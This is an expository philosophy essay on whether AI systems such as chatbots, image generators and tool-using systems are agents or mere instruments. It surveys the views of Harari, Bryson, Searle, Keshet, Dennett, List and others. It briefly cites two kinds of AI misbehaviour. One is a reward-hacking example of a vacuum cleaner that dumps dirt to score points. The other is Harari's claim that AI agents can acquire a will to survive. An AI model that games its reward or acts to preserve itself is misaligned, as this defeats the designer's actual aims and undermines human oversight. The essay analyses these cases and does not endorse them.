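# Whether AI systems are agents or instruments, and what control by natural language shows

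## What the question asks and what kinds of system it is about

People describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the words they use for one another. They say that a chatbot knows the answer, that an image generator chose the colours, or that a credit-scoring program is to blame for turning down a loan. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are literally true. Some think that a few of them are, because some AI systems are agents, things that act as people do and perhaps dogs do. Others think that AI systems are instruments, things through which people act, and that the sentences are at best a handy shorthand and may be confused. Some philosophers hold positions in between. In recent years people have come to control many of these systems by telling them in ordinary language what to do, much as they would tell an assistant, and it is not obvious what this shows about whether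 the systems are agents or instruments.

In an interview on the American television programme *The Daily Show*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025) quotes the remark in *AI is not an agent*, calls the thinking behind it erroneous and says that AI is a tool.

Harari and Margaryan disagree partly because they mean different things by "agent". At Davos in January 2026, Harari said that an agent can learn and change by itself and make decisions by itself (*An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, Digital Watch, 2026). A person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it, he said, but AI is a knife that can make that decision itself. He had earlier drawn the same contrast with the atom bomb, which could not decide whom to bomb, in an interview for the IMF's *Café Economics* (2024). So for Harari, a device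 is an agent if it chooses between outcomes itself instead of leaving the choice to its user. Margaryan's standard is higher. She holds that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, regulating one's own conduct while carrying out a plan) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and conduct), and that machines currently have none of these. A driverless taxi that picks its own route could meet Harari's standard and fail hers.

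The disagreement is more than verbal, though, because Harari's use of "agent" shifts. In the Davos talk he called it an open question whether AI can think. A few minutes later, in conversation with the moderator, he said of AI systems that "if they can think they are agents", which makes agency depend on the question he had left open. He also said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, which is much more than selecting between outcomes.

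### Two definitions of "agent"

In everyday English, an "agent" can be anything that makes things happen. Alvarez and Hyman point out in *Agents and their Actions* that people say oxygen rusts iron and speak of cleaning agents. Nobody denies that AI systems are agents in this sense. The debate is about two narrower definitions, one from computer science and one from philosophy.

In the most familiar computer-science textbook on the subject, Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. An "agent function" pairs every possible history of percepts, the inputs the agent receives at each moment, with an action. Roli's slides based on the book, *Intelligent agents*, write this as f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all percept histories and A is the set of available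 actions. The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. If there is, it sucks; if not, it moves to the other square. This rule determines everything the machine will ever do, which for Russell and Norvig is more or less everything there is to say about the agent.

The definition doesn't mention beliefs or wants, and it is very easy to satisfy, because keystrokes can be percepts and displaying something on a screen can be an action. Gini (2019), in *Introduction to Intelligent Agents*, tells her students that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, then "every program is an agent". Russell and Norvig write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone to understand the calculator. They describe the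 notion as a tool for analysing systems, "not an absolute characterization that divides the world into agents and non-agents". An engineer who calls a program an agent in this sense is therefore choosing a way to describe it, which doesn't imply any claim about minds.

Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly, for the performance of intentional actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. This usage goes back in its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, and the encyclopedia calls the doctrine they share the standard conception. First, the doctrine holds that intentional action is basic and that everything else an agent does derives from it. If you turn on the light and unintentionally alert a burglar you didn't suspect was there, alerting him is still something you did, because it is the same event (or, on a variant of the view, the result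 of one) that was intentional under another description, turning on the light. Second, the doctrine holds that to act intentionally is, at least typically, to act for a reason.

Anscombe's test in *Intention* (1957) is that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which an answer gives the person's reason. Not every answer to "Why?" gives a reason. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" has named a cause, but she had no reason for knocking the cup over.

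Davidson went further and held that reasons explain actions by causing them, which Anscombe did not accept. On the theory that grew out of his work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states make the action sensible from the agent's point of view, such as a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. Many later philosophers add intentions as a separate ingredient. The phrase "in the right way" is needed because of cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip, but is so unnerved by the intention that his hands slip. The desire, the belief and the movement are all present, but he has not acted.

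A thermostat shows how much the two definitions differ. It senses the temperature and turns a heater on or off, so it is an agent by the computer-science definition, and textbooks list it as one. Poole and Mackworth add, in the *Agents Situated in Environments* section of their textbook, that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, although it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. Anscombe's question would be why the thermostat turned on the heater. One answer is that the temperature fell below the set point and a circuit closed, but that is a cause, like being startled. Another is that the room should stay at twenty degrees, which is a reason, but it belongs to the person who set the dial. The thermostat also fails on the standard theory, unless one is willing to say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer.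 A few philosophers are nearly willing to say this, since the standard is easy to meet if ascribing beliefs is right whenever it helps to predict behaviour. Most defenders of the standard theory, however, are realists about the mind and require an agent to actually have inner states with the right content.

### What a thing is for

The instrument view depends on the notion of instrumental function. A thing's instrumental function is what it is for, as determined by the purposes of the people who make or use it. A hammer is for driving nails because people make and use hammers to do that. Poole and Mackworth remark that an artificial agent's preferences are often those of its designer. Similarly, Russell and Norvig's "rational agent" does as well as it can by some performance measure, which a designer typically devises. The measure still comes from the designer when it is badly chosen. For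 example, if the designer of a vacuum cleaner awards points for the amount of dirt it picks up, the machine can get the top score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again.

However, something can have an instrumental function and still be an agent. A drug-sniffing dog is for finding drugs, but it also tracks scents and wants its reward. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Aristotle imagines that masters would not need slaves if "each instrument could do its own work, at the word of command". Slaves had a function in the household that other people had fixed for them, and they were still agents. "It is a tool" and "it is an agent" can therefore both be true of the same thing, although Harari and Margaryan both write as if they could not. Someone who holds the instrument view has to show that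 an AI system is only an instrument, and the fact that people built it for a purpose is not enough to show that.

### Three kinds of system

The dispute is mostly about three kinds of system, and they differ in ways that matter to it.

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train the model in stages. In the first stage, they run it on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Formally, they minimise the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. To produce writing, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. With only this first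 stage of training, a model will continue any document plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant. If the text ends with a question, the model may well continue with more questions, as on an exam paper.

The later training includes reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs instead of comparing its predictions with text that other people wrote. The model generates whole answers, and a scoring procedure assigns each one a number, the reward. The reward may come from a second model that developers have fitted to the preferences of human raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The developers then adjust the weights so that answers with high scores become more probable. A finished chatbot still produces one token after another, but the probabilities it computes are no longer simply estimates of what a human writer would have put next,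 so the claim that "it only predicts the next word" is half true.

Whether training of this sort gives a system goals is a separate question. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, says that reinforcement learning arguably makes language models better at coherently goal-directed behaviour, but warns that a system trained this way may not have the reward as its goal. Training against a score produces behaviour that tends to score well, but leaves open what the system is aiming at, if anything.

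The usual type of image model works by removing noise. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, add a known amount of random noise, and adjust a network until it can estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They do this for a vast number of pictures and at every level of noise, from slight to total. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise. The network uses the user's text to estimate which part is noise, and the program subtracts some of that estimate and passes the result back to the network. They repeat this, often a few dozen times, until a picture is left. The same text with different starting noise gives a different picture. Some newer generators instead produce an image token by token, as a language model produces text. With either method, the run ends when the picture is finished, and the model takes no further action.

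A tool-using system is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and some form of memory, so it continues after the model's first output. A controlling program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a file editor and a way to run code. The model outputs text that names a tool and the input for it. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is complete.

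The industry calls such systems "AI agents", but it uses the term loosely. Mitchell and colleagues found it applied to everything from programs that return one response to one prompt (the text a user types in) to customer-support systems that work through many steps. They rank systems by how much the model's output controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the output. At successively higher levels, the output determines which branch of a program runs, then which tool to call and with what input, then whether to continue or stop. At the highest level, the system writes and runs new code. They also note that these systems are not known to have the kind of mental states that philosophers associate with agency. "Tool-using system" is a more neutral name because it leaves open whether the system is an agent in the philosophical sense, and "agent" alone can then be reserved for that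 sense.

By late 2026 a tool-using system can take a programming task from an engineer, break it into parts, and write and run the code with little or no help. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, working paper updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe a broader range of AI agents, not all of them language models, that pilot vehicles, make financial trades, regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes, analyse data and propose diagnoses. They add that for now people mostly set the end goals of these systems, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, while the system forms the sub-goals and plans. Supporters of the instrument view will stress where the goals come from, while their opponents will stress how much a system has to work out to reach them.

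All three kinds of system are agents by the computer-science definition, as the vacuum cleaner and the thermostat are, but that classification has no interesting consequences. People dispute whether any of the three meets the philosophical standard, or a weaker one that still justifies calling it an agent.

### Four questions that people run together

"Is it an agent?" often stands in for four separate questions: whether the system knows anything, whether it acts intentionally, whether it can be responsible for what it does, and whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it feels like to be that system. Ward cites separate bodies of research on belief, intention, agency and consciousness in AI, and it makes sense to keep them separate because the answers can differ. A completely paralysed person may know a great deal but be able to do almost nothing. A two-year-old who reaches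 for a biscuit because she wants it is acting for a reason, but sensible adults don't hold her responsible as they would an adult who stole one.

The word "responsible" has at least three meanings. A faulty valve can be responsible for a flood in the sense that it caused it. A company can be legally responsible for damage that none of its directors foresaw. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for what one did, which requires more than causing harm or owing compensation for it. Legal standing is also a separate matter. Harari said at Davos that AIs are "obviously not persons", and then asked whether countries would recognise them as legal persons, as many do corporations and New Zealand does certain rivers.

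The questions are connected. If acting for a reason requires beliefs, as the standard theory holds, then a system with no beliefs cannot act. And if blame is for what someone has done, then something that never acts is never to blame. But something can act without being to blame, as the two-year-old shows.

The question of consciousness is the one people most readily bring into the others without saying so. Harari keeps it separate, insisting that AI is an agent while saying in the same talk that "we have zero evidence that AIs can feel anything". He may be wrong about agency, but the two claims do not appear inconsistent. Some philosophers argue that only a conscious being can believe something, act or deserve blame. Consciousness has to be addressed where an argument makes it a condition in this way, but it can be left out elsewhere.

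## The case that AI systems are instruments

A thing can have a function and still be an agent, so defenders of the instrument view need a further argument. Some appeal to the way people control a system's ends. Others argue that nothing means anything to a computer, or that a language model cannot commit itself to what it outputs.

### The argument from function

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that robots are entirely people's responsibility, because people design, manufacture, own and operate them. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, not people whom other people own. Her "robots" include any artificial thing that turns perception into action in the real world, even a digital assistant that only listens and talks. She says people determine a robot's goals directly, indirectly by specifying its intelligence, or still more indirectly by specifying how it acquires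 its intelligence. The last route is the relevant one for chatbots, because people choose the training text, the scoring procedure and when to stop training, but nobody writes a chatbot's behaviour line by line.

One can put the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. The ends that an AI system serves are ends that its makers or users have set.
2. If a thing serves only ends that others have set, then what it does is something they do through it.
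3. So what an AI system does is something people do through it.

Bryson applies this to fault. If a tool causes damage, the operator is ordinarily to blame, though the manufacturer may be if the tool was badly made. She sees no technological reason to assign blame differently for an autonomous mobile gun than for a cash machine or a dishwasher, however much sensing and logic engineers add to the gun. In a 2023 interview, Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), she added that technology expresses its users' intentions and also what the company behind it allows them to do. On her account, a chatbot that seems to resist its user by refusing a request may be serving the company instead.

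Margaryan likewise sees the person as the actor, who uses an AI tool on some object to reach an outcome of their own. She even objects to describing people as "collaborating" with AI, because collaborators must be capable of comparable intentional action or responsibility. She quotes the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 expected people to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work. Tool-using systems now do much of the hypothesising and checking too, so the argument has come to depend mainly on people setting the goals.

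The second premise is the problem, because organisms also got their ends from outside. Evolution gave people hunger and fear, and their parents gave them many of their ambitions, but nobody thinks that evolution is the one acting when a person eats. Bryson offers something like an answer in her slides for the *Ethics panel* at IJCAI, a large AI conference. She writes that our authorship of robots is "fundamentally different" from our relationship to humans or other evolved systems. She is right that there is a difference. Evolution has no purposes, so an animal can't be its instrument, whereas a robot has a maker who wanted something from it.

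But deliberately making something for a purpose is not enough to make it a mere instrument either, because it may also have ends of its own. Shepherds deliberately bred border collies over many generations to want to herd, and a collie now wants to round up sheep whatever the shepherd wants. Parents sometimes conceive a child partly so that she can donate bone marrow to a sick brother, and she grows up to be as much of an agent as he is. Applying the second premise to an AI system therefore requires knowing that the system has no wants of its own.

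The first premise is also open to doubt, because "determine" is ambiguous. Developers who train a system against a score determine its behaviour in the sense that they cause it, but they may cause behaviour that none of them wanted. It would be odd to say that they are then acting through the system, just as it would be odd to say that a breeder bites the postman through his dog, although the breeder may have to pay for the damage. Bryson can call such behaviour a malfunction and blame the manufacturer. That may be a good rule for assigning fault, but it doesn't settle whether the system is an agent or an instrument.

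Bryson may not need a stronger conclusion. She calls a digital assistant "an agent, an actor", and she distinguishes autonomous robots from avatars that people steer remotely, which have no internal motivation. Much of her case is about which way of thinking about robots is appropriate, rather than which is accurate. She argues that people who take robots for persons will spend time on them that they could have spent on other people, and that companies will use machines to shed responsibility. Her example is an unstaffed railway station, where no one apologises or finds you a taxi when the Sunday train fails to stop. These are reasons not to treat a machine as a person even if it does, in some sense, act.

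*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) includes this concession in its definition of an "agentic tool", an AI system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives and constraints remain grounded in human design and use. This seems to me about as much as the argument from function can support, and it is weaker than the claim that AI systems are only instruments.

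### The argument from meaning

Wanting or believing something means being in a state that is about something. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a confusing term because it doesn't specifically concern doing things on purpose. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it. A state has intrinsic intentionality if it has meaning for the subject who is in it. Derived intentionality belongs to things that are about something only because people interpret them.

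Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought with intrinsic intentionality. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer display of 22°C also seems to be about something, the temperature of the room. But if the room is at 15°C, Keshet points out, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. The display is about the temperature because people designed it and read it that way. If they all agreed to read the same digits as a bus number, nothing inside the thermometer would make them wrong.

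If computers have only derived intentionality, they have no beliefs or wants of their own, and by the standard theory of action they cannot act. The best-known argument that computers have only derived intentionality comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it, and Schank's program could produce the same answer. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

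Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with one another purely by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, they call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call what he returns "answers". The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has carried out every step of the program, so carrying out a program cannot be enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a later formulation in which Searle extends the point to every digital computer, because no computer has, simply as a computer, anything that the man lacks.

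Searle also explains why people are tempted to think otherwise. He writes that our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. In his view, any intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

The most common objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can respond that the man's head would now contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, since the supposed Chinese system would know only which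 squiggle follows which. He adds that by the same reasoning we might have to say that a stomach understands.

Searle's answer is not conclusive. We can tell that the man doesn't understand Chinese, because we can imagine asking him. But the dispute is about what a second system in his head would understand, and asking the man can't settle that. The thought experiment is also hard to imagine when the program is a modern language model. A model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly two hundred billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, so a man who did one operation a second would take more than six thousand years over it. The speed doesn't affect Searle's logic, but it should make us less confident about what we would find in such a room.

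Even if Searle's argument succeeds, it is too narrow to establish the instrument view. He holds that machines can think, because brains are machines that do, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, and might even be made of different material. He denies only that something can think solely by virtue of running a program. To conclude that a given AI system has only derived intentionality, one must add that its hardware lacks the relevant causal powers. Searle thought this was obvious of the computers he knew, but he described those powers only as whatever in the brain produces intentionality.

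The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a related difficulty in 1990, the symbol grounding problem. Keshet describes it as the problem of how symbols in a purely symbolic system could get meaning that doesn't depend on outside interpreters. A model trained only on text can learn that "lemon" tends to occur near "sour" and "yellow", but those are also words, and the model has never seen or tasted a lemon. Keshet concludes that without sensorimotor or experiential contact with the world, such a model cannot acquire meanings of its own.

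This conclusion has held up less well than Searle's, because many models are no longer trained on text alone. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and multimodal chatbots take in photographs and sound. Keshet replies that the grounding of these systems remains limited. He cites studies in which models rely too heavily on text and underuse images and sound, so that they describe things that are not there. But this reply depends on how well current models combine their inputs. This part of the argument would no longer hold if engineers corrected the imbalance, and even now the models have some grounding.

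Searle gave a more radical answer to people who proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and legs. Suppose that some of the Chinese symbols reaching the man come from the camera, and that some of those he hands back move the robot's legs. He knows none of this, and the symbols still mean nothing to him. If Searle is right, no amount of training on pictures will help. But then lack of grounding is no longer the problem, because the symbols now have the causal connections to the world that they were supposed to lack.

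The thermometer does not settle the matter either. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is not working as it was built to, but a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle may be working exactly as its developers built it. Its output is wrong because the battle took place in another year, so the case looks a little more like the woman and the dog. Keshet can reply that only people hold the chatbot to the standard of truth, and that treating it as if it had beliefs (Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance") helps to predict it without making anything meaningful to it. He must then explain what makes a state meaningful to a system. If the answer is that the system must be conscious, his argument depends on a claim about consciousness that he does not defend, and he says he is neutral about what intentionality ultimately consists in.

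### The argument from commitment

Keshet's own argument goes on from here. Its conclusion is about moral responsibility, but most of its premises are about agency:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to take its actions as its own, which Keshet calls self-attributed action.
3. Being an agent of this sort amounts to having the free will that matters for responsibility.
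4. Systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, have no intrinsic intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own, so they lack free will of this kind.
5. Therefore such systems are not fit to be held morally responsible.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The lie expresses a commitment to a course of action, however bad, but the movements of the seizure do not. His example for the second premise is a person who intends to keep a promise. She understands the intention as committing her to something. Later, she can recognise that she has kept or broken her word, and stand by what she did or repudiate it. Under the third premise, free will is a matter of acting for reasons and owning what one does, so an action can be free even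 if earlier causes determined it.

The conclusion follows from the other premises without the third, but the third helps Keshet respond to the idea that a chatbot chose its answer because it could have given a different one to the same prompt. The answers differ only because a program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, say 60 per cent for "yes" and 40 per cent for "no". Developers can sharpen or flatten the probabilities, restrict the draw to the most probable tokens, or remove chance by always taking the top one. Keshet says that a random draw introduces indeterminacy but not authorship. This is surely right, since a roulette wheel could also have stopped elsewhere and yet didn't choose where to stop.

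However, the randomness doesn't count against choice either. If developers switch it off, whether the system chooses is still an open question. Anything in a language model that amounted to weighing reasons would have to happen before the draw, in the computation that makes "yes" more probable than "no". So Keshet needs a separate argument that no weighing happens there.

He finds one in how developers train the models. During training, he writes, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, never from its own output, and sampling plays no part. The training objective encodes statistical regularities in language use, not meaning or truth. He infers that the model's competence comes from recognising patterns, not from grasping what they mean.

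That fairly describes the first stage of training, but not reinforcement learning, which works on answers the model itself has sampled. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which opposes the agent view, reports that the most recent large models rely on tens of thousands of people to rate their outputs. When the score depends on whether a program passes its tests, training favours answers that work over those that are merely common.

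The correction weakens Keshet's argument for the fourth premise more than the premise itself. He can no longer say that training rewards only statistical resemblance to human text. But a system whose weights change when its answers score well has not thereby endorsed the answers or taken responsibility for them. Keshet makes a similar point about reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps or several candidate answers before the final one. He argues that selecting a candidate because it is the most frequent, or because an outside procedure scores it highly, is not the same as recognising a reason for it. The fourth premise could therefore still be true, although it doesn't follow from the facts about training.

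The inference was doubtful even for the first stage. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, not truth, yet it has produced animals that can do geometry, so one has to look at what the trained system can do. As an illustration, not an experimental result, Keshet describes a model that says in one conversation that promises ought to be kept, justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. But a user can show a current chatbot both answers and ask it to reconcile them, and it will usually make a reasonable attempt. Keshet would presumably call the attempt more text, which means nothing to the model. The argument from commitment would then depend on the argument from meaning and be open to the same doubts.

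The two halves of the fourth premise would also prove different things. If language models lack intrinsic intentionality, then by the standard theory they don't act at all. If they lack only the capacity to take their actions as their own, they may be like a very young child or a dog, who do things for reasons without undertaking commitments in Keshet's sense.

### Large models as cultural technology

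Farrell and Gopnik, with the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, compare large models to writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have accumulated. A market price, for example, compresses a lot of information about who makes what and at what cost, and a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model similarly compresses a huge body of human writing or pictures, with some loss, and lets people do new things with it, such as turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's outputs.

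In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They also explain why using a chatbot doesn't feel like consulting a library. People find large social systems hard to think about and tend to picture them as agents, and they have always passed on information through stories about invented agents. "Chatbots are the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit," Farrell and Shalizi write. They add that someone with the right access can trace a model's output back to individual source texts and their authors.

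The account explains well how a system could produce humanlike text without having a humanlike mind. It also differs from Bryson's view. The earlier job applicants contributed to the new cover letter, but they had no purpose for it and are not acting through the chatbot. Only the user, the developers and the company could be doing that.

The comparison alone does not show that large models aren't agents, because something can transmit culture and also be an agent, as teachers and translators are. The argument also depends on the claim that large models lack abilities characteristic of intelligent agents: to perceive and act on a changing world, to build new models of it, to revise those models as evidence comes in, and to devise new goals. Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial system could in principle have such abilities, since human brains do, and that some work in robotics aims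 at them. In March 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from the human capacities.

Their claim fits an image generator that produces one picture, or a chatbot that answers one question, but it fits a tool-using system less well. Unlike a library catalogue, a system that runs a program, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again is responding to something outside itself and correcting its course, even if its weights stay fixed while it works and someone else set the task. Of the four abilities, devising new goals is the one people still mostly keep for themselves, which brings the dispute back to what it would take for a system to have a goal of its own.

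## The case that some AI systems are agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a thing has goals if treating it as having them lets you predict what it will do, whether or not you can find some special ingredient inside it. Most defenders of the agent view draw on this idea, although several require more than he did.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to what a thing is made of. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its designer meant it to, so you can expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set without knowing how it works inside. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever would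 get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

Suppose you are playing chess against a program and carelessly move your knight to a square where it attacks the program's queen but can be taken by a pawn. The program receives every move, so it ought to believe that the knight is attacking its queen and that the pawn can capture the knight. Its goal is to win, so it ought to want to keep its queen and to take any piece it can without losing anything in return. You therefore predict that the pawn will take the knight. You could be wrong, perhaps because the program has found a forced checkmate, but then you would explain its move by another of its beliefs.

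In principle you could make the same prediction from the program's code, by working through every position it examines, or from the voltages in its circuits. Either method would take far longer than the game, and the result would apply only to that program. The prediction from the intentional stance applies equally to a program with completely different code and to a competent human player. From this stance you can also predict that you will probably lose to a strong program, but you can't predict which of twenty reasonable moves it will choose in a quiet position, since you would have to play as well as the program to know.

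List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. For Dennett, there was no further fact to discover about whether such a program really has beliefs and desires.

### List's three conditions

List worries that this makes agency depend largely on the observer. He keeps Dennett's test but treats it as evidence of agency. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but having one isn't the same as being able to drive. Similarly, List thinks that if we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it really is one, just as the success of explanations that appeal to gravity is evidence that gravity exists. On his version, unlike Dennett's, the test can give the wrong answer.

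List's subject is free will, for which he gives three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: the system can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there is more than one thing it could do.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

In his view, beliefs represent how things are, and desires either represent a state to bring about or rank such states. A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who hurts someone does not.

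In the third condition, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would have kept his arm down if he had not intended to vote that way, but he would still have raised it if he had had the same intention and slightly different activity in his neurons. The intention therefore explains the action better than the exact state of his brain does. For an AI system, the question is whether its goals and its representations of the world ever explain its behaviour better than the details of its algorithm do.

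List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can meet the second condition, even though its state at one moment fixes its state at the next. He distinguishes two levels of description. A micro-state specifies every bit in the machine. A macro-state, such as "it is looking for a route to the airport and believes that the motorway is blocked", is coarser, and many micro-states fit it. Suppose that two micro-states, s₁ and s₂, fit this macro-state, and that the program chooses the coast road if it starts in s₁ and the hill road if it starts in s₂. Only one choice is possible given the exact micro-state, but both are possible given the macro-state. List holds that the macro-level possibilities are the ones that matter for choice, because that is the level at which we describe anything as choosing.

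This may look like a trick, since a roulette wheel described only as "spinning" also has many possible outcomes. List can reply that the wheel fails the first condition because it isn't an intentional agent, but then the second condition adds little. List more or less accepts this. He argues that when we explain what something does by its goals, we already assume that it had several options and picked one in light of those goals.

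Some philosophers object that AI systems do nothing until a person starts them. Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, concludes that we should speak of collaborations in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. List replies by comparing such a system to an animal that hibernates for part of the year and is an agent for the rest. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. The hibernation comparison answers the objection about who starts the system, but not Bryson's argument from function, which is about whose ends the system serves.

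List thinks there are good reasons to treat many AI systems as having beliefs and desires, but he mainly aims to supply the criteria, not to judge whether any current system meets them. Other philosophers have looked more closely at particular kinds of system.

### Looking for beliefs inside a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024, published version 2026) examines whether language models satisfy existing theories of belief and desire. Nearly all these theories require both internal states that represent the world and dispositions to act on those states.

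Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have representations. Different philosophers have held that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, affects behaviour, takes part in sensible reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it represents, or owes its role to a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions.

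Their main example is an experiment by Li and colleagues on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. The researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. It learned to output legal moves. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to use the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a list) to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe's error rate was only 1.7 per cent.

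A successful probe doesn't by itself prove that the model computes the state of the board. The activations might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that list. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to represent a board with one disc changed, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model was evidently using the information the probe had found.

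Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a test of GPT-3, a model trained only on text. Given a few examples that matched numerical colour codes with names for shades of red, it could match codes with names for blues. It had learned how colours are related to one another, which bears on the complaint that such a model learns only how words go together.

Neither experiment shows that a model wants anything, and Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have the dispositions to act that desires require. They think tool-using systems provide striking new evidence. Such a system can divide a programming task into parts, write a plan, run tests and change the plan when they fail, and it is easy to describe it as having beliefs about the code and a desire to satisfy the user. But they point out that the user sets the goal, that each session starts from a blank slate, and that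 several stages of training, combined with instructions from the developer and the user, may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. They conclude that the question is open.

A system could act for a reason even if its goal comes from someone else, just as an accountant has a reason for filling in a tax return that her employer assigned. But she also has her own reasons for doing the job, and it isn't clear that the system has any. Starting each session without memory of the last matters less where developers let a system save notes between sessions. Inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because a system that is pulled in different directions from one task to another may not have any lasting goal.

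### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, work in the other direction. They begin with what a chatbot evidently does and ask what it must be like to do it. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. They regard this as a simple observation. They then add seven links:

1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
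2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are a kind of action.
5. Anything that acts has intentions.
6. Anything that has intentions has goals.
7. Anything that can select answers to questions and actions to suit its goals can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", a view they call the Whole Hog Thesis. This is a much stronger conclusion than Goldstein and Levinstein's.

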